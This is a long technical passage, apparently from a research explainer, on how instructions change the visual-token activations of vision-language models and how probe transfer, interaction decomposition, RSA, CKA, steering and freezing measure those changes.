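The excess is uncertain. The intervals for the share kept extend 0.11 to 0.19 either way, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow because his training sets overlapped. Only the interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B excludes the prediction. For the instruction-tuned models, the probes kept a larger share than predicted in two families and a smaller share in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

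The small changes in AUC don't rule out a loss. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval for the change on the distilled model extends down to −0.045. A second set of prompts, OR-Bench, gives better support for the claim that nothing was lost, with changes across all eight successors ranging from −0.015 to +0.053.

The rotation was also mostly not specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. An angle between the colour directions found under two instructions needs a similar baseline before it can count as evidence that the model represents colour differently.

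The thresholds transferred much less well than the rankings. Tsatsos set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On the same base model, these thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Changing the model also affected the error rate at the probes' default threshold. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. Anyone who reuses a probe as a monitor would have to refit its bias, even if the AUC has barely changed.

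These results compare models whose weights differ because of further training. A new instruction changes only the input, so the angles and losses here can't predict what happens when a request switches from colour to shape.

Transfer can fail badly even between models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applied fixed probes to models that were still in training, and the probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required a correction that also stretched or skewed the activations along about 16 to 64 dimensions.

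## Testing directly whether the instruction alters how images differ

A probe can't detect changes perpendicular to its weights, and a shift in the mean activation can make it fail even when the differences between images are unchanged. A researcher who has activations for the same images under both instructions can avoid both problems by comparing the activations directly. This comparison tests whether the instruction moved every image's activation by the same vector or moved some differently from others.

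### The additive model

For several images under several instructions, we can write each activation as

*x* = overall mean + image effect + instruction effect + interaction.

The image effect is the image's average activation over all the instructions, minus the overall mean. The instruction effect is the average activation over all the images under that instruction, minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of an activation after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of split and stress that it is an exact identity, so it can't fit badly. If the interaction is zero for every image, the instruction caused only a mean shift.

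With two instructions, the researcher subtracts each image's activation under one instruction from its activation under the other, then subtracts the average of these differences. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Image | Shape instruction | Colour instruction | Difference | Difference minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (2, −1) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
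| Blue square | (−2, 1) | (−2, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |

The average difference, (1, 2), is the mean shift. I'll call the last column the remainder. It is twice the interaction under the colour instruction, because the formula divides the remainder equally between the two instructions. The remainder shows that the colour instruction pushed red and blue apart.

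Adding the same vector to all four activations under the colour instruction would change the fourth column but not the last. The vector also cancels when we subtract one image's activation from another's, so the red square minus the blue square would still be (6, 0) under the colour instruction, compared with (4, 0) under the shape instruction.

An interaction can be a rotation, a stronger or weaker signal, or more scatter among images of the same colour. Uniform scaling also counts, because multiplying every activation by *s* shifts an image's activation vector *x* by (*s* − 1)*x*, which differs from image to image. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* illustrates this with simulated groups of 300 neurons. The response patterns for different values of a second variable formed parallel copies when that variable added to the neurons' responses,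 but the copies tilted when it multiplied them.

The researcher can separate scaling from other changes by centring both sets of activations and fitting a single scale factor before computing the remainder. In the example, the best factor is 1.4, which leaves a remainder of (0.2, −0.4) for the red square. A single factor can't account for the whole change because the gap between the colours grew by half while the gap between the shapes stayed the same.

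### How large and how consistent the interaction is

A model's activations contain almost no measurement noise, so a researcher will find a nonzero interaction almost anywhere that the text can influence the visual tokens.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, show how readily interactions arise. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class each influenced what came next. In some languages the two influences only added up, but networks with a nonlinear step still developed an interaction between word and class, which purely linear networks cannot do. At the widest layer, the interaction's median share was only 0.56%, but its confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

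Rejecting the additive model is therefore weak evidence. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) applied the same model to a language model's log-probabilities for correct answers, with facts in place of images and question formats in place of instructions. The paper used ten paraphrases of each question as repeated measurements and rejected additivity at every training checkpoint. The interaction's growth during training, to 23% of the variance in the final model, is more informative.

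Houghton and colleagues measure the size of each component by adding up the squared lengths of its vectors and dividing by the total for all components. In the table above, the image effect accounts for 83%, the instruction effect for 14% and the interaction for 3%. The interaction still widens the gap between red and blue by half, so a small component can have a large effect on one property. It therefore helps to report the change along the class direction as well.

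No general threshold defines a large interaction share. In six pretrained language models, Houghton and colleagues found that by the last layer the interaction between a word and its use as a noun or verb had a share of 10% to 24%, compared with 5% to 9% for its use as a subject or object. A vision experiment needs a baseline from its own model, such as the interaction that appears when one irrelevant prefix replaces another of the same length. Comparing each instruction with an irrelevant prefix then shows whether the colour request, the shape request or both altered how the images differ.

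The interaction should also recur in new images. Suppose the remainder for each red image has a part of length 1 that all red images share and a part of length 10 that is specific to that image. Then only about 1% of the remainder's squared length relates to redness. Houghton and colleagues isolate the repeatable part by splitting their data in half, estimating each component in both halves and taking the dot product of the two estimates, which mostly cancels the peculiarities of individual examples.

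For colour, the researcher would average the remainders of half the red images, do the same with the other half, and multiply the two averages. The two halves can also use different wordings. Arora and colleagues varied the names, nouns and dates in their prompts without changing the task, and averaged their results over ten such versions. To check that the result depends on colour, the researcher can shuffle the colour labels among the images a few thousand times and count how often the product is as large.

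### When a transfer drop and an interaction come apart

Taylor and Xu called the drop an indirect measure, and they use four possible arrangements of the activations to explain why. The table shows a version with invented coordinates. The researcher has trained a probe under instruction A, where red is at (1, 0) and blue is at (−1, 0), so its boundary is the vertical axis.

| Red and blue under B | Red minus blue | Interaction? | Does the old probe work? |
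|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | (2, 0) | No | Yes |
| (2, 2) and (−1, 3) | (3, −1) | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 2) and (1, 2) | (2, 0) | No | No, it calls both red |
| (0, 3) and (0, 1) | (0, 2) | Yes | No, both are on the boundary |

In the third row, the whole arrangement has shifted, and centring restores the probe's accuracy. If accuracy on the same images is still lower after centring, there must be an interaction. An interaction doesn't always lower accuracy, though, as the second row shows.

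Noisier test data can also lower transfer accuracy. But in a fixed model, more scatter under B means that the instruction moved the representations of different images differently, which is by definition an interaction.

Even when failed transfer reflects an interaction, it is little evidence of how large the interaction is. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, a brain-imaging study, notes this limit in its own data. Its results are consistent with the brain combining rule and sensory modality nonlinearly, but they show only that the effect was large enough to prevent transfer.

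### Pattern-difference decoding

Taylor and Xu's 13 participants looked at grey pictures from eight categories: faces, bodies, houses, cats, elephants, cars, chairs and scissors. The pictures came in blocks of ten, with each block drawn from one category. In the oddball task, participants pressed a button if a picture from another category appeared. In the one-back task, they pressed it if the same picture appeared twice in a row.

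Both tasks required attention to the objects' shapes, so a difference in brain activity between them was less likely to mean that people had attended to different features than if one task had been about colour and the other about shape. Taylor and Xu also discarded the blocks that contained a target, so the remaining blocks were visually identical across the two tasks.

To test for an interaction they used pattern-difference decoding, which they had introduced in an earlier study of colour and form. It works like this:

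1. Take the activity patterns for two categories under one task, such as cats and cars, and subtract one from the other.
2. Do the same for these categories under the other task.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell which task a difference pattern came from, and test it on scanner runs left out of the training.
4. Repeat for all 28 pairs of categories.

If the task adds the same pattern to every category, that pattern cancels in the subtraction and the classifier stays at chance (50%). Accuracy above chance means the difference between cats and cars depends on the task. Taylor and Xu also tested whether the difference between the tasks depended on the category, and averaged the two results.

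The classifier combines small effects that may point in different directions across many voxels. In the earlier study, *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) found through several analyses that early visual areas encode colour and orientation partly in combination. They found no such evidence for colour and curvature.

The table shows some of the 2024 results. The posterior odds are the probability that decoding is truly above chance divided by the probability that it is below.

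| Region | Transfer drop | Interaction in the group | People with a significant interaction | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas (V1–V4) | No | No | 5 of 13 | 1.32 |
| Ventral object areas (LOT and VOT) | Yes | Yes | 7 of 13 | 3.00 |
| Dorsal parietal areas (IPS2–4) | Yes | Yes | 8 of 13 | 3.07 |
| Inferior IPS | Yes | No | 5 of 13 | 2.99 |
| Superior IPS | Yes | Yes | 8 of 13 | 6.92 |

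The ventral areas lie along the underside of the brain and help recognise objects. The dorsal areas are in the parietal cortex, along a fold called the intraparietal sulcus (IPS).

Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 75%, and the highest value, 6.92, to 87%, so Taylor and Xu are right to call the evidence moderate. The first three rows don't show that the interaction is absent from early visual areas, because its strength did not differ significantly between the three groups of regions. Inferior IPS has a drop but no significant interaction. Its odds are almost the same as those of the ventral areas, so the test may have missed a weak effect there.

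The two measures mostly agreed. In every region, people with a larger drop in category decoding also tended to have stronger pattern-difference decoding. But when Taylor and Xu trained a classifier to recognise the task from one category and tested it on another, they found no significant drop in task decoding in any region, including those with an interaction.

### Comparing the distances between images

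Finding an interaction doesn't show how the instruction changed the arrangement of the images. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the arrangements by measuring the distance between every pair of images under each instruction, then correlating the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that images close together under one instruction are also close together under the other.

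Taylor and Xu compared the eight categories instead of single images. They measured the distance between two categories by how accurately a classifier could tell them apart, which gave 28 distances per task. They correlated each person's distances with the average of everyone else's, once within the same task and once across tasks. Dividing the second correlation by the first corrects for noisy measurements, and squaring the result gives a share of variance. A value of 1 means the task made no difference.

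In the dorsal areas the value was significantly below 1, so the distances had changed. Among these 13 people, those with a stronger interaction also had less similar distances across the two tasks (*r* = −0.58). In the ventral areas, Taylor and Xu found an interaction but no change in the distances, so they describe the ventral change as a shift or rotation.

A shift alone can't explain the result, because it would cancel out in the pattern differences. A rotation would fit the result, as would a uniform strengthening of all the category differences, which barely affects a correlation between distances. Several regions did distinguish categories better in the one-back task.

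The null result for changes in distance in the ventral areas also comes from a small group. The difference between the ventral and dorsal areas is better supported, because Taylor and Xu compared the two directly and found a significantly larger change in the dorsal areas.

### Does a rotation change the content?

Taylor and Xu hold that a rotation doesn't change content, because they identify content with the relative similarities between categories, which a rotation preserves. If cats were closer to elephants than to cars before the rotation, they still are afterward, and a retrained classifier can separate the categories just as well. Similarity measures often treat rotated representations as equivalent too. As *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes, rotating the coordinates leaves RSA scores the same, although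 it can change the cosine between an old vector and a new one.

The case for answering yes is that a model's later layers have fixed weights. Rotating the four activations under the shape instruction in the first table by 90 degrees moves the red square from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and the red circle from (2, −1) to (1, 2). The blue square and circle move to (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The distances between the activations stay the same, but a probe that classifies a positive first number as red now labels both circles red and both squares blue. Similarly, a later layer that relied on the first number for colour would receive information about shape instead.

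But the prompt can also change how a model uses its activations. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) added one fixed vector to the activations of frozen language models. The vector's effect on the output could reverse when the prompt asked about a different role. Later computation might therefore compensate for a rotation, or change the effect of a direction that hasn't rotated.

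I think yes is the better answer when the question is what this particular model can do with the image, because the weights in its later layers stay the same for every prompt. No is better when the question is what information an outside reader could recover. In both cases, "the arrangement rotated" or "the distances changed" describes the finding more clearly than "the content changed".

### Running the tests on visual tokens

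The instruction has to come before the image, as in a transfer test at the visual tokens, and all the instructions and irrelevant prefixes should be the same length. The researcher can then compute the remainders separately for each token on the object.

For pattern-difference decoding, the researcher pairs each red image with a blue one that has the same shape and position. The order of subtraction must be the same for every pair, say red minus blue. If half the pairs were reversed, the differences within each instruction would point in opposite directions, and a linear classifier could not separate the instructions. Test pairs should contain only images not used in training.

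High accuracy here is weak evidence of a large difference, because a classifier may separate even two wordings of the colour request almost perfectly. The lengths of the remainders are a better guide to the difference's size.

Song and colleagues applied RSA to visual tokens in this kind of experiment. They made 36 pictures, each showing one object in a different combination of six colours and six shapes, and asked the model about either the object's shape or its colour. At each layer, they averaged the object's visual tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of pictures. They then correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns, one in which pictures are alike if they share a shape and one in which they are alike if they share a colour.

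The shape pattern fitted better than the colour pattern under both questions. Asking about colour narrowed the gap, weakening the shape pattern's fit and improving the colour pattern's. When Song and colleagues subtracted one set of similarities from the other, they found that the shape question mainly made different shapes less alike, in layers 16, 19 and 22. The colour question had a subtler effect, making objects of the same colour more alike by layers 25 and 28.

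These subtractions are harder to interpret when they use cosines, because a shift in the mean activation can change cosines even though it leaves ordinary distances the same. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an image-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two pictures whose image-specific vectors have a cosine of 0.9 then have an overall cosine of 0.98, and two whose image-specific vectors have a cosine of 0 have an overall cosine of 0.80. If the instruction only shortens the shared vector to length 1, the overall cosines fall to 0.95 and 0.50. The second pair appears to have moved much further apart, although nothing specific to either picture has changed.

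The shape result looks much like this, so a shift could account for part of it. But in this simple case a shift can't account for the changed fits, because it changes every cosine by the same linear formula, which leaves their correlation with an ideal pattern unchanged. The fits are therefore the better evidence of an interaction. Still, this analysis used only one wording of each question and had no irrelevant prefix for comparison.

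Centring the activations under each instruction before computing cosines avoids the problem. *Context Is King* (2026) did this, using RSA to compare how language models arranged concepts under three prompts that differed only in their closing instruction. Under all three instructions, the models arranged the concepts as the prompt described.

A researcher can also analyse both instructions together. For 36 images under two instructions, the researcher compares all 72 activations with one another and tests how well their similarities fit a shared colour, shape and instruction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) did something similar with text, testing whether a language model's attention heads produced more similar outputs for prompts with the same concept or for prompts with the same question format.

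### CKA across instructions

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another common measure of whether two arrangements match. To compute linear CKA, the researcher centres the activations under each instruction, then takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, including each image with itself. This gives one list of dot products per instruction, and the score is the cosine between the two lists. The score is 1 if the arrangements differ only by a shift, a rotation or uniform scaling.

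*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used CKA to compare a language model's activations for the same 100 queries under 19 opening instructions in five categories. A linear classifier could identify the instruction's category at every layer, but CKA fell only at certain layers, and for safety instructions it stayed near 1. The study concludes that the model encodes safety instructions without restructuring its computation in response.

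A mean shift would produce the same result, since it makes the instruction easy to read and leaves CKA at exactly 1. But CKA can also be close to 1 when there is an interaction. In the table of four images at the start of this section, the colour instruction widens the gap between red and blue by half, yet CKA is still 0.99 because the largest differences between images dominate the score, and colour is the largest difference under both instructions.

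The largest differences between real pictures may have nothing to do with colour or shape. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), variation irrelevant to the task can dominate both RSA and CKA. In synthetic pictures, an object's position might dominate them, but the researcher can prevent this by comparing only images with the object in the same place.

A few dimensions with extreme values can have the same effect. Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation for this reason. This may not always be necessary for visual tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) found no systematic evidence of such dimensions in the visual tokens it examined, but Abhinandan and colleagues found them in Qwen3-VL-8B. As with a probe, the scores are worth computing both with and without standardising.

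## What the instruction changed and whether the model uses it

Researchers measure transfer drops and interactions from activations alone, so neither shows whether a change affects the model's answers. Later layers may be insensitive to the directions in which the activations changed, just as a probe's output stays the same when activations move perpendicular to its weights. The change may also come too late. Once information about an object's colour has moved to the last token, further changes to colour at the visual tokens no longer affect the answer.

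Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B simple diagrams of lettered nodes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although probes could read the direction from its activations. (They scored each layer by its best position, so a small excess over chance could be luck.)

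They then tested whether the model used the information the probes could read. They took every visual token from which a probe could identify, say, a node's shape, and replaced its activation with an average one. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. At the language model's input, replacing the informative tokens lowered the model's accuracy on shape by 52.0 percentage points more than the control did. The difference was 10.4 points at layer 18 and zero at layer 35. The probes' accuracy barely changed across these layers, so at layer 35 the shape was still readable but the model's answers no longer depended on it. A transfer drop at that layer would probably not have affected the answer.

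Changes caused by an instruction can also be irrelevant to the model's answer. Abhinandan and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations of visual tokens into words using the model's own output layer. When a question about whether an adult was chasing a child came before the image, patches that otherwise gave "boy" and "running" gave "ahead" and "chase". Qwen3-VL-8B still answered wrongly. It answered correctly when they repeated the question after the image, although the visual tokens were identical in both prompts.

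On NaturalBench, asking the question both before and after the image worked no better than asking it only at the end. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right pictures, asking twice raised the score from 31.8% to 37.5%. The altered tokens may have contributed to that gain, but repeating the question may have helped too.

### Adding, swapping and freezing

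To test whether the model uses a change, the researcher has to alter activations during a run and see whether the answer changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining a readout with such a test is stricter than using either alone.

One method, called steering, replaces an activation *x* with *x* + *αv*, where *v* is a vector and *α* sets the strength. *Line of Sight* (2025) averaged a vision-language model's activations for each of two classes of image, took the difference between the averages as *v*, and added it at every image token. If the caption then describes the wrong class, moving activations along *v* can affect the model's output.

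Salazar and colleagues used another method, causal patching, which swaps activations between runs. The model itself produced the inserted values, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose how strong to make the intervention.

Freezing keeps the activations at chosen positions fixed to their values from one layer while the other positions continue to change. If the answer changes, the model needed some of the updates that freezing prevented.

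### A mark on the object in question

An instruction might change visual tokens by marking the object the question is about or by strengthening the attribute the question asks for. Song and colleagues used adding and freezing to study both possibilities in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mainly on synthetic pictures of three coloured shapes.

The first evidence for a mark comes from the probe described earlier. In the early to middle layers, it could tell queried objects from unqueried ones, but only when the text before the image stated a goal. It failed when that text was empty or purely descriptive, so probably nothing in the pictures themselves revealed which object the question would be about.

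To test whether the model uses the mark, Song and colleagues built a steering vector from pairs of questions. For a picture of a red heart and a green triangle, one question asks how many shapes are red and the other asks how many are blue, so the heart is relevant only to the first. They subtracted the heart's activations under the second question from those under the first, and averaged the differences over many examples. Some pairs for Qwen2.5-VL contrasted "red" with "not red", so that both questions contained the same colour word.

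They then added the vector to an object's tokens to make the model treat it as relevant, or subtracted it for the opposite effect. They used 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Task | Accuracy before | Intervention | Intended change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 94% | Add to an uncounted object, or subtract from the counted one | From 1 to 2, or from 1 to 0 | 60% |
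| Yes/no | 89% | Add to an object that doesn't match, or subtract from the one that does | From no to yes, or from yes to no | Near 100% |
| Spatial | 99% | Subtract from the correct object and add to the other | The model names the other object | Near 100% |

Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse, but at high strengths they could sometimes change a count from 1 to 0 or an answer from yes to no, since damaging the object's representation may be enough to do so. Song and colleagues therefore excluded any strength at which random vectors began to succeed. Changes from 1 to 2 and from no to yes are better evidence than changes from 1 to 0 and from yes to no, because the model has to treat a previously excluded object as relevant.

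Steering vectors, like probes, can be transferred between tasks to test whether they still change the model's answers. Vectors from one task usually changed the answers on the others, which suggests that the model uses a similar mark for all three. However, the spatial vector did not transfer well to counting.

One possible reason is that the spatial vector comes from comparing a question about the left object with one about the right object, so some object in the picture is relevant each time. The vector may therefore encode "this object and not the other one", which is little help when the model should count both. Counting was also the hardest task to steer with its own vector.

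Vectors from the synthetic pictures also worked on COCO photographs. Transfer between tasks was weaker there, but still far better than with random vectors. For example, after the researchers moved the mark from one object to another, Qwen2.5-VL named the wine glass when asked what was to the left of a bottle.

### Measuring strength along a fixed direction

Song and colleagues also found that asking about an attribute strengthens its representation at the visual tokens. They measured this along vectors built from pictures without any text. The vector for red is the average activation of red objects minus the average of all objects, scaled to length 1. Each object covers a block of four by four tokens, so they computed a separate vector for each of the 16 places in the block. To get the reading for red, they took the dot product of each token's activation with the vector for its place and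 averaged the results over the block.

The experiment compared probe readings under three texts placed before the image. One instructed the model to focus on colour, another instructed it to focus on shape, and the third, the baseline, described the objects in the picture. Each instruction raised the reading for its own attribute above the baseline. The baseline also named the colours and shapes, so mentioning them can't by itself explain the rise.

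This kind of change can have little effect on accuracy when the colours are already far apart. If an instruction moves the red and blue averages from 3 to 4.5 standard deviations from a probe's boundary, the colour signal grows by half, but accuracy rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. A retrained probe would reveal no more than the old one, because the direction that separates the colours is the same.

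The average reading is also limited, because it doesn't show how much the readings vary. If the variation among red objects also grows by half, red and blue are no easier to tell apart than before. The researcher should report the standard deviation of the readings as well as their average.

As a control, Song and colleagues measured the readings for colours and shapes that didn't appear in the picture, and these changed much less. Readings for an object's own shape were higher under the shape instruction than under the colour instruction, while readings for absent shapes were lower. They interpret the lower readings as active suppression.

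The way the vectors were built offers a simpler explanation. If the six colours are equally common and their averages are equally far from the overall average, the six vectors add up to zero. Any movement that raises the reading for red by 1 must then lower the other five by 0.2 on average. So when the reading for an object's own colour rises, the readings for absent colours must fall slightly on average, whether or not the model suppresses anything.

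The same arithmetic supports their main result. A mean shift raises some of the six readings and lowers others by the same total, so its effect on the reading for each object's own colour cancels across objects of all six colours. Uniform scaling would raise the colour and shape readings together, but each instruction mostly raised the readings for its own attribute. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the object, which makes it an interaction.

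An instruction can also strengthen attributes it doesn't ask about. When two objects overlapped, asking the model to describe the front or back one raised the readings for that object's colour and shape. Questions about the object to the left or right of another had a similar effect in the late layers, several layers after the mark became readable. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then strengthens its attributes. The order of the layers fits this account but doesn't show that the first step causes the second.

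### Freezing the object's tokens

To test whether the strengthening affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object that a spatial question was about, starting at a chosen layer. They measured the model's confidence as the score for that object's colour minus the score for the other object's colour, both taken at the last token. They did the same for shape.

Freezing reduced the gap at every starting layer, including the last few, where the strengthening was greatest. Freezing later reduced the gap less, as expected, because it prevents fewer updates. The gap measures confidence, which can fall without changing the answer. That may be why freezing still had an effect in the late layers here, while Yoshida and colleagues found no effect on accuracy when they replaced tokens at layer 35.

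Freezing prevents every later update to the object's tokens, not only those that strengthen the representation of its colour. It also leaves late layers with activations from an earlier layer, which usually have smaller norms. The result shows that some later processing at the object's tokens contributes to the model's confidence. To attribute the effect to colour, the researcher would have to remove only the change along the colour vector.

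A second experiment comes closer to this. Song and colleagues added or subtracted the vectors for colours and shapes at layers 20, 22 and 24, at the object in question or at the other one. Adding the relevant attribute widened the gap and subtracting it narrowed the gap, and the gap varied much more when they did this at the object in question. The strength of colour at that object can therefore affect the answer. It is less clear how much the smaller, natural change contributes, because they chose the range of strengths themselves.

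### Poor probe transfer with successful steering

The interventions so far tested a change that a probe or projection had already found. Interventions can also cast doubt on a conclusion drawn from a failed transfer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models represent the order of objects in a picture. They trained probes on visual tokens at the point where they enter the language model, before any instruction can affect them. The transfer is therefore between kinds of picture, but a drop in accuracy is interpreted the same way.

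One probe on Qwen2-VL-2B learned to tell the left object from the right one in COCO photographs. It was right on 94.1% of held-out horizontal pairs but only 60.0% of vertical pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the vertical pairs, "left" counted as "above" and "right" as "below". A researcher might reasonably conclude that the model represents horizontal and vertical order separately.

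Cui and colleagues then added the horizontal probe's directions to the visual tokens and asked the model about vertical pairs that it had previously got wrong. This corrected 33.3% of the failures. Directions from a probe trained on vertical pairs corrected 35.2%, and random directions corrected 1.9%. They ran similar tests between COCO and What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects:

| Source of the probe | Target pictures | Probe accuracy on target | Failures corrected | Corrected by target's own probe | Corrected by random directions |
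|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, horizontal | COCO, horizontal | 85.7% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 16.0% |
| COCO, horizontal | What'sUp, horizontal | 92.4% | 32.4% | 43.2% | 11.7% |
| COCO, horizontal | COCO, vertical | 60.0% | 33.3% | 35.2% | 1.9% |

In these tests, transfer accuracy poorly predicted whether a probe's direction still affected the answer. The probe that transferred worst corrected nearly as many failures as the target's own probe, while the one that transferred best corrected far fewer.

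An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in each activation encodes whether an object comes first or second, and another encodes its horizontal position. Both are informative for horizontal pairs, so a probe trained on those pairs gives them equal weight. For vertical pairs, the first number averages 1 for the upper object and −1 for the lower one, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 4. The old probe is right only 60% of the time on vertical pairs, because variation in the second number often outweighs the difference in the first. A probe that used only the first number would be right 84% of the time.

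Adding the old probe's weights to an activation raises the first number by the same amount, regardless of the second. If later layers use the first number to compute vertical order, the addition can change the model's answer. The direction is then good for steering vertical order even though it is bad for reading it.

Cui and colleagues similarly suggest that horizontal and vertical order share a "first/second" component. Because this is plausible, poor transfer doesn't establish that the representations are separate. The probe's 60% accuracy is also reported without an AUC or a refitted bias, so a misplaced decision boundary could account for part of the drop.

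The evidence for a shared component has weaknesses too. The percentages are consistent with 54 vertical failures. If there were 54, the two probes differed by a single picture, and the 95% interval around 33.3% runs from about 21% to 46%. The method also adds the same vector at every visual token, which only shifts the mean there, so any stronger order signal has to arise in later layers. Cui and colleagues re-tested only the questions the model had got wrong, so a general push towards answering "above" could explain some of the corrections.

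The equivalent test for instructions needs two tasks whose answers both depend on colour, such as naming an object's colour and saying whether two objects match in colour. The researcher takes the class direction found under one instruction and adds it under the other. If the second instruction asked for the object's shape instead, there would be no colour answer to change, so the test would be uninformative.

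### Why the best probe may steer badly

Probe weights are often the wrong vector to add when steering a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions in three text models, ranging from the difference between the class averages to that difference adjusted for the variation within each class, as a typical probe adjusts it. They set each direction's strength so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

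The earlier example of a weakly penalised probe helps explain why. Adding that probe's weights would push the activation mostly along the dimension in which red and blue hardly differ, while adding the difference of averages would push it almost entirely along the dimension that separates them.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that had a large effect on later computation. This improved steering substantially and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The original probes had used some directions that helped detect the concept but had little effect on later computation. If an instruction changes only those directions, it can lower transfer accuracy without affecting the model's answer much.

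Reading can also transfer better than steering, the reverse of Cui and colleagues' result. When Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between models, the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference-of-means directions kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. A researcher who claims that two conditions share a representation should therefore say whether the evidence comes from reading the representation or from steering the model's answer.

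### Failed interventions

An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores the information. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering had no effect for some concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. An intervention may also have no effect because it covers too few positions.

Cui and colleagues ran into the second problem. They showed a model pictures of three coloured squares in a line and asked for the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. They then swapped the activations for the left and right positions, using a second picture chosen so that the swap changed the order information but not the colours. Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the tokens for the strips of background in line with the squares, the model gave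 the colour of the square on the other side.

The squares' tokens also mattered. When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the visual tokens before they entered the language model, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, with chance at 33%. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, because the language model had worked out the order itself and stored it in those tokens. The first experiment had missed this because a stronger signal in the background tokens either outweighed it or made it unnecessary.

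### Successful interventions through the wrong route

An intervention can also succeed by making the model do something it never does with ordinary input. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways in the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

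Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden routes to four text models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. They then used a method that searches for the most effective direction to swap between runs. When the hidden routes produced unusual activity in single units, 81–100% of the method's successes in a pronoun task depended mainly on those routes. Two common measures of how far an altered activation lay from natural ones couldn't reliably identify these successes.

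The problem seems to be rarer without planted routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in single units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% relied on it in one grammar task when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction that normally carries the information.

Song and colleagues made their steering vectors by averaging the changes that real instructions cause, so these vectors are less likely to work through such a route than a direction found by searching for one that succeeds. But adding a vector at high strength could push activations outside their natural range. Comparing the added vector's length with the size of the natural difference between a queried and an unqueried object would help check for this.

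### Tuned strengths, synthetic pictures and few models

Song and colleagues used validation examples to choose the steering strength and a block of 15 consecutive layers, then measured success on separate examples. The success rates describe the best intervention they found, but don't measure how much the mark contributes when nobody intervenes.

Tuning had a large effect on some of Cui and colleagues' results. When they used the best strength for each picture, adding the order directions corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures on COCO. This would raise its accuracy from 53% to 72% if every correct answer stayed correct. When they used one strength for every picture and re-tested all of them, adding the directions corrected 22.6% of the failures but made 18.5% of the correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The same strength lowered accuracy on some unrelated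 visual tests by up to five points.

Qwen2-VL-2B did better in the full re-test, rising from 60.0% to 70.9%. But when Cui and colleagues chose the strength for horizontal pairs on one set of failures and tested it on another, they corrected only 10 of 31, compared with 5 of 31 for random directions. They tested a horizontal probe on vertical pairs only in this model, and they chose the strength on the same failures they reported results for.

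The evidence that instructions strengthen colour and shape comes entirely from synthetic pictures, in which objects line up with the grid of visual tokens. In photographs, objects overlap and their edges cut across patches, so it's harder to say which tokens belong to which object. Song and colleagues tested the mark on photographs, but they didn't test whether instructions strengthen colour and shape there.

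They also studied only two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and even models of similar size can work differently. Cui and colleagues found that Pixtral-12B, unlike the other four models they tested, seems to compute the order of objects mainly in the language model instead of taking it from the image encoder.
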